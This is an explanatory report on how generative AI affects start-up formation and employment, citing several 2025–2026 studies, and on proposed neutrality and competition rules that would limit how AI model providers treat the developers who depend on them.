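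Computing power still limits a provider's reach, because every product it launches needs some. Amazon could add a garlic press to its site without taking anything away from its other products. By contrast, OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, which was costing about $15 million a day, and moved the chips to coding and business products.

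## Whether AI-era start-ups create enough jobs

Cursor hired about 250 people while competing with Claude Code for customers, but one company can't show whether start-ups as a whole are adding jobs. AI can do much more of the work in some industries than in others, so economists have used difference-in-differences to compare more and less exposed industries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

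### Older start-ups cut staff while new ones opened

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, using data from July 2021 to August 2025. They took the companies from Crunchbase and PitchBook, two databases of firms that might attract venture capital, and counted staff from LinkedIn profiles. They measured each start-up's exposure to AI as the share of its employees' tasks that AI could do, based on the jobs it had just before ChatGPT came out.

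Employment fell by 3.1% at the median start-up, where about 40% of tasks were exposed to AI. For a start-up with the average staff of 11, that is about a third of a job. The fall was about 8% at a start-up whose tasks were all exposed, but hardly any start-ups are like this.

Hiring barely changed, but more people left. At the median start-up, about 6.3% of staff left each quarter instead of 5.8%. Among fully exposed start-ups, employment fell by about 19% where the founder had a computer science degree and 5% at the rest, presumably because technical founders could adopt AI sooner.

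The smaller teams seem to have produced more. Full exposure made a start-up about 25% more likely to rank in the top fifth by sales and about 20% more likely to raise venture capital in a given quarter. This fits Normyle's account of founders who can do without their first hires, but it also means that successful start-ups now create fewer jobs.

Gupta and colleagues compared start-up formation in 8,665 markets, each one industry in one state, up to February 2025. In markets with above-median exposure, about 6% more start-ups opened than the trend elsewhere would predict. Venture capital firms that had invested heavily in exposed markets probably contributed to this increase by making about 8% more first investments, which were about 12% smaller on average. The new start-ups employed about 5% more people in total, although the average one was smaller than before.

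Total start-up employment in the exposed markets was 0.5% lower, with a margin of error from a 2% fall to a 1% rise, so new start-ups roughly made up for the cuts at older ones. For the offset claim to hold, new businesses would also have to hire people who lose their jobs at banks, publishers and call centres. On these figures, start-ups added no net jobs for them to fill.

Even the rough balance is a little doubtful. Gupta and colleagues also found that the exposed markets had about 1% more start-ups and that the average start-up was about 4% smaller, which together would imply a 3% to 4% fall in employment. This probably differs from their estimate of total employment because large markets count for more in that estimate than in the estimate of average size. New start-ups may have made up for the cuts in large markets such as California software but not in smaller ones.

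### Why the estimates of new firms differ so much

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured exposure by what people actually ask AI to do, using Anthropic's data on the tasks in Claude conversations, and compared industries above and below the median. Their headline figures come from four datasets:

| Estimate for more exposed industries | Source of the data | What it covers |
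|---|---|---|
| 20% more new firms | Data Axle, a commercial business directory | New single-location firms in detailed industries, 2020–2024 |
| 3.8% more business applications | Census Bureau | Applicants for a tax ID in broad sectors, January 2020 to April 2025 |
| Nearly 25% fewer staff per start-up | Crunchbase and LinkedIn | 42,537 start-ups at the end of their first calendar year, 2020–2024 |
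| 7% more employment in new firms | Census Bureau workforce statistics | Employees of firms less than two years old |

Workforce statistics show a 7% gain in employment, although multiplying these figures together implies a 10% loss. If 100 start-ups with four staff each became 120 with three, employment would fall from 400 to 360. The two results don't contradict each other because they describe different firms. The 25% fall in staff per start-up comes from technology start-ups with LinkedIn profiles, while the 7% gain includes every restaurant and building firm with a payroll.

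The 20% figure deserves the most caution. The averages Bena and colleagues report imply that their Data Axle sample has about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau projected about 310,000 new employers a year over the same period. The paper's method also gives every industry equal weight, and half of the yearly counts were seven firms or fewer. An industry that went from three new firms to four would count as much as one that went from 1,000 to 1,250, and either kind of increase would be enough to produce the headline result.

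The Census figure of 3.8% covers far more firms, and a survey of founders supports a similar figure. For *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026), the payroll company Gusto asked 1,051 people who had started businesses in 2025 about their use of AI. Sixty percent had used it to help them launch, and half said it made the process much faster or cheaper, but only 3% said they probably wouldn't have started without it. If they are right, AI increased the number of new businesses by about 3%.

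Founders may underestimate how much they relied on AI, and someone who started a business because AI took her job wouldn't count that as help from AI. Still, a few percent is a better guess for the whole economy than 20%. It is much smaller than the rise in applications since 2019, so most of that rise must have other causes.

### The size of the 7% gain

The 7% gain in employment at new firms is the best evidence for the offset claim in any of these studies, because the Census Bureau's workforce statistics cover nearly all private employers. The estimate is only marginally significant, with a margin of error from a 1% fall to a 17% rise. Monthly pay at the same firms rose by about 5%, which suggests they were competing harder for staff.

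The gain is also small in absolute terms. In the average industry that Bena and colleagues studied, firms less than two years old employed about 18,000 people, so a 7% gain is roughly 1,400 jobs. Older firms there employed about 460,000, so a 0.3% cut in their staff would cancel the gain. The study found no clear change at older firms, but its margin of error includes a 1% fall, or about 4,600 jobs.

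Half of the roughly 260 industries were in the exposed group. If those industries were of average size, 1,400 jobs in each would total about 180,000. If AI displaced 1% of the 160 million employees in the US, those jobs would replace about one in nine of the jobs lost.

### Smaller new firms in China and on American payrolls

The largest study, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), used records of 12.8 million companies registered in China between 2021 and 2024. It divided the country into about 166,000 cells of roughly five square kilometres and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with AI patents each gained about five extra companies a quarter. Together they gained about 51,000 extra companies a quarter, or 6% of all new registrations.

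All the increase came from companies with registered capital under 1 million yuan, while fewer large ones opened. Registered capital is the money owners commit to a company, so it is a poor guide to how many people work there. Cai and colleagues also left out sole traders, who would include many of the one-person businesses that interest Normyle.

The extra companies may instead reflect China's lifting of Covid restrictions in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, if busy commercial districts recovered faster than the rest of their cities. Cai and colleagues tested for something like this by looking at places with many patents unrelated to AI, and found almost no effect there. That is reassuring, but slides for the same project, *AI as Cofounder* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), show that about a third of the extra companies were shops, which a reopening would also help.

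American payroll records also show smaller new firms, but only in some industries. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026) uses records from Gusto's customers to compare businesses founded in 2024 with those founded in 2023. After 12 months, the 2024 businesses in information and professional services had about 6% fewer staff, with no clear difference in other industries. The gap was about 16% in the San Francisco Bay Area and close to zero outside the big technology hubs.

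Bowen compared only two years, so the 6% drop in staff per new business could be due to something else that changed for technology firms between 2023 and 2024. The records also leave out founders who never set up a payroll, so the real drop is bigger if AI lets more people put off hiring altogether.

When Terrazas asked new business owners why they weren't planning to hire, AI ranked low, well behind worries about demand and costs. AI may still reduce their need to hire, since an owner who can manage the work with AI may say that she doesn't have enough customers to need anyone.

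### How long the new firms last

These studies mostly count firms at or soon after opening, so they can't show how long the firms last. The closest thing to a measure of survival comes from Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software and other users vote on it. Kim, Kang and Song (2026) analysed 160,143 launches there in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023, and by 2025 solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches.

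Before ChatGPT, 4.9% of solo launches on Product Hunt had an update on the site within a year, compared with 3% afterwards. But there were more launches, and if solo launches doubled, the number with an update would still have risen by about a fifth. The measure is also crude, because a product can have thousands of paying customers even if its maker never posts about it there again.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams' share of each day's ten highest-ranked products rose from 50% to 53%. They conclude that solo founders are launching more without reaching the top more often. But because the top ten has a fixed size, it can't show whether the number of good solo products grew. A solo founder who earns a decent living from the day's 25th-ranked product supports the offset claim as well as one at the top.

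A small drop in the survival rate would cancel out the gain in new firms. Suppose half of all new firms normally last five years. Without AI, 100 firms open and 50 survive. With AI, 106 open, but if only 47% survive, there are still about 50. The extra firms are the ones that were not quite worth starting before AI, so they are probably less likely to survive than the rest. But an owner with no wages to pay can keep going through a bad year that would close a firm with three employees.

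### Who loses a job and who starts a firm

The people who left exposed start-ups were mostly junior staff and those doing hands-on work such as writing code or analysing data, while managers tended to stay. Gupta and colleagues used LinkedIn to trace where they went next. Nearly half of the extra departures were followed by at least six months without a new job, and most people who found one seem to have moved to lower-paid work. Some who appeared jobless may just have been slow to update their profiles, but the timing fits layoffs more closely than moves to better jobs.

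About six of every 100 extra departures were to start a company, and the true figure could easily be zero. At six in 100, each company would have to employ about 17 people, including the founder, to replace all the lost jobs. New start-ups in the markets that Gupta and colleagues studied had about six people.

So most displaced workers would need to find jobs at companies that other people start. Bena and colleagues studied the LinkedIn profiles of about 15,000 founders. In exposed industries after 2022, founders were more likely than before to have done technical work that AI can help with, and less likely to have been managers. They were also about four percentage points more likely to have come from a fast-growing employer, against an average of 10% for all founders. Bena and colleagues conclude that opportunity attracted these founders, and that few started a company because they had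 lost a job.

The evidence for that is fairly thin. Founders in exposed industries were about three percentage points more likely to have come from a fast-shrinking employer, though this result could be chance. After 2022, founders became about 13 percentage points more likely to take a pay cut in the more exposed industries and 15 points more likely in the less exposed ones. These figures rest on estimated salaries, but they suggest that founding a company pays less well than it used to. According to Terrazas, job loss was a motive for 10% of Generation X founders, the highest share of any age group.

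The new jobs also don't match the lost ones very well. Bena and colleagues found that software developers rose from 6.6% to 11.3% of start-up employees, while the shares of marketing managers and general managers fell. A start-up in an exposed industry employed about as many people in highly exposed jobs as before, but fewer people in every other kind of job. This mix of jobs may help an experienced developer whose employer is cutting back, but it does little for a junior marketing assistant who needs somebody to hire and train her.

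### What the studies leave out

Most of this evidence predates the providers' main product launches. Gupta and colleagues' data on markets end in February 2025, the month Claude Code came out, and the Data Axle and Chinese figures end in December 2024. Anthropic's tools for law, finance and small businesses arrived as late as May 2026. The studies therefore largely measure what AI did for founders when providers sold them models but competed with them in only a few markets.

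None of the studies measures how many jobs AI has eliminated across the economy. Comparing industries misses anything that affected all of them equally, such as a general fall in hiring. It can also count founders who only switched industries as additional founders. Suppose 100 software firms and 100 restaurants would have opened without AI, and AI leads three of the would-be restaurant owners to start software firms instead. The comparison then shows 6% more software firms than restaurants, although the total is still 200.

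Gupta and colleagues come closest to measuring job losses elsewhere. In a separate sample of 464,877 American firms, they found that employment fell by about 3% at fully exposed companies more than 25 years old with over 1,000 staff. If about 35% of the tasks at such a company are exposed, which is typical of listed firms, the fall is around 1%. That is about 10 jobs at a company with 1,000 employees, and replacing them would take nearly two extra start-ups of six people.

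### If providers deter founders as Apple did

Leyden found that Apple's launches cut the number of new independent apps by about 22%. If competition from providers deterred founders as strongly, the 6% gain in start-ups would disappear once it affected enough of them. If s is the share of new firms affected, the gain is gone when:

1.06 × (1 − 0.22 × s) = 1

This gives s = 0.26, so providers would need to threaten about a quarter of new firms. The result depends heavily on the starting gain and the strength of the deterrent. The table shows the required share in each case, including with the 14% fall from Leyden's more cautious methods.

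| Rise in new firms due to AI | If entry deters 22% of founders | If entry deters 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (from founders' own answers) | 14% | 21% |
| 6% (start-ups in exposed markets) | 26% | 40% |
| 20% (Data Axle firms in exposed industries) | 76% | The rise never disappears |

The share that providers threaten depends on what new firms do. Bena and colleagues used AI models to read the websites and profiles of 21,510 Crunchbase start-ups. Of those founded in 2023 or later, 43% sold a product or service built around AI. Among AI start-ups of all ages, about 1% developed core models or infrastructure, 44% had a main product that depended heavily on another company's model, and 51% combined outside models with substantial work of their own.

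Multiplying these shares suggests that about 19% of recent Crunchbase start-ups rely heavily on a provider, and about 41% rely on one at least to some extent. The 26% threshold falls between these figures, and the comparison is fair because the 6% gain also comes largely from Crunchbase companies. Providers could therefore cancel the whole gain among technology start-ups if they deterred partly dependent founders as well as heavily dependent ones, but probably not if they deterred only the heavily dependent.

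The share is much lower among new businesses of all kinds. Information, finance and professional services made up about 21% of business applications in February 2026. If firms in those sectors relied on providers as often as Crunchbase start-ups do, and firms in other industries never did, between 4% and 9% of all new businesses would be affected. The figure is similar in China, where software and internet companies made up about 5% of the 12.8 million registrations in Cai and colleagues' industry figures. Software companies there showed no clear increase after ChatGPT.

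This range is probably too high for firms that rent a model, since most new accountants and consultants don't sell AI products. It may be too low for firms that a provider could hurt, because a translator can lose clients to ChatGPT without having paid for an API. But the figure seems unlikely to reach a quarter. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox*, based on a nationally representative survey in 2025, found that 8.4% of business owners without employees and 20% of those with one to nine employees used generative AI at all.

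If providers affected 4% to 9% of new businesses and deterred 22% of their founders, about 1% to 2% fewer businesses would start. The 3% gain that founders attribute to AI would shrink to between 1% and 2%.

The loss of jobs could be proportionally larger than the loss of firms. The Census Bureau expects only about one in 18 business applicants to become an employer within a year, while the Crunchbase start-ups that Bena and colleagues studied averaged 4.6 people by the end of their first calendar year. Deterring the founder of one such start-up may prevent more jobs from being created than deterring a dozen people who would have sold crafts online.

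All these calculations apply an estimate from the App Store to a different market. Some developers whom Apple deterred probably made other apps instead, so 22% is probably too high for the effect on the total number of founders. But it could be too low, because a provider can enter more markets at once than Apple did.

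## Rules that would limit how providers compete with their customers

A founder might worry less about her supplier if a contract or a law limited what the supplier could do to her. At the moment, neither gives her much protection.

### What providers' terms allow

In March 2026, Brookings compared the competition clauses that developers accept when they sign up for a provider's API. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Google bars developers from using its services to develop competing models, and OpenAI bars them from using its models' output for that purpose. Brookings treats all three as policies that let a provider disconnect rival applications, but the Google and OpenAI wording it quotes covers only rival models. The lease checker could therefore compete with a lease tool from Google or OpenAI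 without breaking these clauses, but the start-up could be in breach of Anthropic's terms as soon as Anthropic launched such a tool.

Anthropic hasn't enforced that clause strictly, since it still supplies Cursor. Its other cut-offs hit companies that train their own models. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, whose staff were using Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position, because xAI was a customer of Anthropic's own customer. But a company that trains models could use Claude to improve a direct rival to it. A lease checker can't do that, so these cases are weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat one.

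Anthropic and OpenAI also say they won't use customers' information to copy their businesses. Such a promise helps the lease checker only if it covers billing records, and the start-up can't verify what the provider's product managers look at.

A developer could ask for better terms, such as a guaranteed speed or a long notice period. Cursor's contract gave it 76 days to prepare for losing OpenAI's models, while Windsurf had less than a week. But a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars a month has little power to negotiate, so it will usually have to accept the standard terms.

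### US antitrust law

The Sherman Act forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals. A developer that sued its provider under the act would have to show that the provider had monopoly power, which US courts rarely find in a company with less than half of a market. Anthropic had the largest share of API spending in 2025, at 40%.

Even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer accused a telephone company of filling rival carriers' orders more slowly than its own, and the Supreme Court ruled that this did not support an antitrust claim. An older case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), allows a narrow exception when a monopolist abandons a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. Windsurf might have compared itself to the competitor in that case, because Anthropic turned away a customer that wanted to pay for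 more. But Anthropic wasn't a monopolist, and it blamed a shortage of computing power. Brookings concludes that developers can expect little from current antitrust law.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for large companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm in each case. It can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. By April 2026, the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, such as Google Search, the App Store and WhatsApp. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been designated. Google had, but not for access to its Gemini models.

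Many respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted the DMA to cover AI fully, but the Commission decided in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) that the law did not need amending. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe this as a decision not to expand the DMA to generative AI. However, according to the Commission's Q&A, *DMA Review*, the DMA already applies to AI that forms an integral part of a designated service. The Commission will also assess whether to designate some AI services as "virtual assistants", a category already in the law.

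Designating ChatGPT as an assistant would probably help businesses that reach customers through it, such as Canva, more than businesses that rent OpenAI's models. The same is probably true of designating it as a search engine, since that would also cover the chatbot and not the API. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced in August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine under that law, which is separate from the DMA. The DMA also covers search engines, so Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* argues that a gatekeeper designation no longer looks far-fetched.

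So far, the Commission's AI cases have mainly protected AI companies from older platforms. It has required Google to make Android work with other companies' AI assistants and to let competitors use its search data. Search Engine Journal reported that chatbots with search functions can qualify for that data. In December 2025 the Commission also opened an antitrust case against Meta for shutting other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. In April 2026 it sent Meta new charges as a step towards interim measures, which would reverse the exclusion while the case continues. The Meta case is the closest European parallel to Windsurf's cut-off. Interim measures matter a great deal to small firms because a start-up that loses access on five days' notice can't wait years for a ruling.

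On December 8, 2026, the Commission designated its first gatekeepers for cloud computing, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Neither service met the law's usual size thresholds, so the Commission relied on factors such as lock-in and switching costs, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. That approach might one day suit model providers, whose customers can also find it hard to leave. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* that the competition chief, Teresa Ribera, named AI and cloud as top priorities and promised more cases. The Commission had also fined Google €890 million that year for self-preferencing.

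The process is faster than most antitrust cases but slow for this market. The new duties will take effect about 19 months after the cloud investigations began in November 2025, including the six months the two companies have to comply after designation. Anthropic released its 13 industry tools in about 15 months.

### Proposals for neutrality rules

A neutrality rule requires an essential business to treat customers in similar circumstances alike. English courts imposed a similar duty on innkeepers in the fourteenth century, and Congress later imposed one on railways and telephone companies. Ramzanali and Rajan wrote a sample statute for AI models, partly copied from the Communications Act of 1934. Their statute would ban "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to model versions. The provider's own products and the companies it has invested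 in would count as customers.

The statute would also ban some practices outright. A provider could not favour its own products when computing power is scarce, charge customers for switching or for using several models, or bundle a model with unrelated products. It also could not use private business information from a customer's app, probably including token counts, to compete with that app. Madsen and Vellodi's theory suggests that such a ban on using data could backfire in markets without big hits, and that letting the provider use the data after a delay might work better.

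The draft has no size threshold. It defines a foundation model as roughly any component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which could include a spam filter. A solo founder who rented out her own small model would therefore have the same duties as OpenAI. Congress could easily fix this by exempting small companies.

Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing or prioritising service. This would help developers plan, but a provider could still publish a fair-sounding policy while secretly slowing a rival's service. Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement open, suggesting a federal agency, state attorneys general or private lawsuits. They prefer a new law to a Federal Trade Commission rule, which they expect companies to challenge in court, and to voluntary promises, because violations of these often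 go undetected. States could also act alone, as California did with its 2018 net neutrality law.

Besanson proposes four duties for designated providers:

- Give outside developers service close to what the provider's own products get, and publish response times, error rates and usage limits.
- Keep records of how an assistant chooses between tools, including any commercial relationships, and don't systematically choose the provider's own tool when another is objectively better.
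- Offer similar customers fair terms, and don't punish those who also use other providers.
- When only some customers can use the best model, publish the reason, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set conditions for a wider release.

A provider would have these duties only if it met four conditions, which Besanson scores from 0 to 1:

| Condition | Threshold | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic's coding business |
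|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' dependence on its models | Above 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reach of its own products | Above 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gap between its own service and rivals' | Above 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | Not yet observed |
| Customers' switching costs | Above 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Besanson would designate Google and OpenAI and keep watching Anthropic's coding business until someone measures a gap. But for Google and OpenAI, Besanson relies on the doubtful estimates discussed earlier, not on measured gaps. A provider can also meet the third condition by withholding its best model from enough customers, but by Besanson's figures Google and OpenAI fall far short of that. Regulators who applied the conditions strictly couldn't designate anyone until they had measured the gaps.

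The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a US bill from 2021–22 that its supporters later reintroduced, would ban self-preferencing by large online platforms. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably cover AI models, but only after the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department had jointly designated a provider's service. They favour a rule written for AI models because it would apply to every provider without that step. In March 2026, Brookings thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law in that political climate.

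### A provider that speeds up its own coding tool

Suppose a provider sells a coding tool and also supplies the model behind a customer's rival tool. Identical requests take 2 seconds in the provider's tool and 2.6 seconds in the customer's. A coding agent that makes 50 requests in a row would take 100 seconds in the provider's tool and 130 in the customer's. Programmers might well notice the difference, but the customer sees only its own times and may assume the model is slow.

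The customer has almost no legal remedy today unless its contract promises a certain speed. A US court would ask whether the provider was a monopolist, and even if it was, the Supreme Court rejected much the same complaint in *Trinko*. In Europe, the DMA would help only if the Commission had designated the service. The customer's best option is to switch to another provider with an equally good model, if it can find one.

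The sample statute by Ramzanali and Rajan lists speed and latency, so the customer would have a plausible claim. The provider couldn't use a chip shortage as an excuse, because the statute forbids it to put its own products first in a shortage. It could still offer everyone a faster service at a higher price, since the proposal allows different tiers.

Suppose a provider charges its customer $100 a month per programmer for the standard service and $200 for the fast one, which costs the provider $80 to run. If both companies use the fast service and sell their tools for $150 a month, the provider makes $70 per programmer and the customer loses $50. The statute also covers unfair charges, but a regulator would have to decide whether the provider should charge its own tool the same $200, and then inspect the provider's internal accounts. The cost difference may matter more than speed in practice,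 since Cursor's trouble in 2025 came largely from subscriptions that included far more computing than the same money would have bought through the API.

Under Besanson's proposal, an auditor would run the matched-request test described earlier. Besanson suggests tolerating a gap of 0.10 to 0.15, but on an abstract quality scale that doesn't translate directly into seconds. If regulators treated the gap as a percentage, they would allow the customer's tool up to 2.3 seconds, and 2.6 would be a breach. The provider could reply that its tool uses different instructions or stored text, which also affect speed. The auditor would have to decide which of these differences are ordinary product features and which are unfair advantages.

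An audit can also find a real decline without finding its cause. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to other models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that ordinary capacity limits or changes in what people asked the model to do could have produced the same pattern.

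### Objections to neutrality rules

A provider could comply with an equal-service rule by making its own product worse. In the earlier example based on Besanson's model, the provider chose a quality of 0.79 for its own product and 0.50 for each rival. Suppose it has five rivals and must choose one quality, q, for everyone. With market shares fixed as before, it stops improving the service when:

0.126 + 5 × (0.049/q − 0.018) = 6 × 0.16q

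This gives a q of about 0.52, so the quality of service barely improves for rivals and falls by a third for the provider's own customers. Rivals would still benefit from facing a weaker competitor, but the result is poor for users. The example assumes that the provider pays separately to improve each company's service. If one improvement to its computing systems speeds up everyone's requests, equal service costs much less and the rule looks better.

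Providers may also invest less if they can't earn as much from their own products. Besanson accepts this and therefore proposes allowing some difference in treatment instead of requiring strict equality. Besanson estimates that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year, and that a rule would recover much of this even after some loss of innovation. But the estimate relies on a guessed harm of $8 to $25 per user from service gaps that nobody has measured. It also assumes that the lost innovation would offset only 10–20% of the gain, so it doesn't establish that the benefits outweigh the lost investment.

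Leyden found that Apple's launches reduced new apps in most markets but not all, so a rule that treats every market alike would also fit the evidence badly. Neutrality rules partly avoid this problem because they restrict how a provider treats its rivals, not whether it can enter their markets. The word "unreasonable" also lets a court consider the circumstances, though the statute's outright bans do not. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that special regimes like the DMA can quickly become outdated, while general competition law can adapt. The Commission would point to the cloud designations as evidence that the DMA can adapt too.

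Users would lose something if a rule removed products they like, as the experiment that hid Amazon's brands suggests. Brookings opposes banning model providers from selling applications, partly because of the skills they bring to coding. The sample statute wouldn't ban such sales either, but its rule against bundling could cause a similar loss. Read literally, it might stop a provider from selling a chatbot and a coding tool in one subscription, or from including an AI model with email.

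The rule may also be unnecessary while developers can switch providers. Brookings thinks cutting off a rival might fail today for that reason, but still wants a rule because the few leading providers are all moving into the same business markets and could all shut rivals out. A neutrality rule would not help companies whose products a general chatbot replaced, such as the Chinese essay-writing business. It would help most with sudden cut-offs and unfair pricing, which mainly threaten application developers.

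Safety creates the hardest cases. The sample statute lets providers refuse to serve companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or on sanctions lists, and it protects compliance with laws and court orders. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for fraud and security risks, but they wrote only that the law doesn't "require" providers to protect against them, which doesn't clearly permit providers to refuse service. The draft also doesn't expressly cover limits on models that a provider considers too dangerous to sell widely, or limits that officials request without a legal order. A provider would have to persuade a court that such limits were reasonable.

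Besanson's fourth duty deals with dangerous models more directly. Besanson judged that Anthropic had met the duty's requirements for Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. Anthropic had published its reasons, included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the model's early users, and promised a wider release once safeguards were ready.

Fable 5's limits on helping with AI development would be much harder to judge, because Anthropic's rivals are among those with the strongest legitimate need for that help. A regulator would have to decide whether a real safety concern justified a restriction that also protected Anthropic's business. Both proposals would at least have made the limits harder to hide, since they require providers to publish the restrictions they place on customers.
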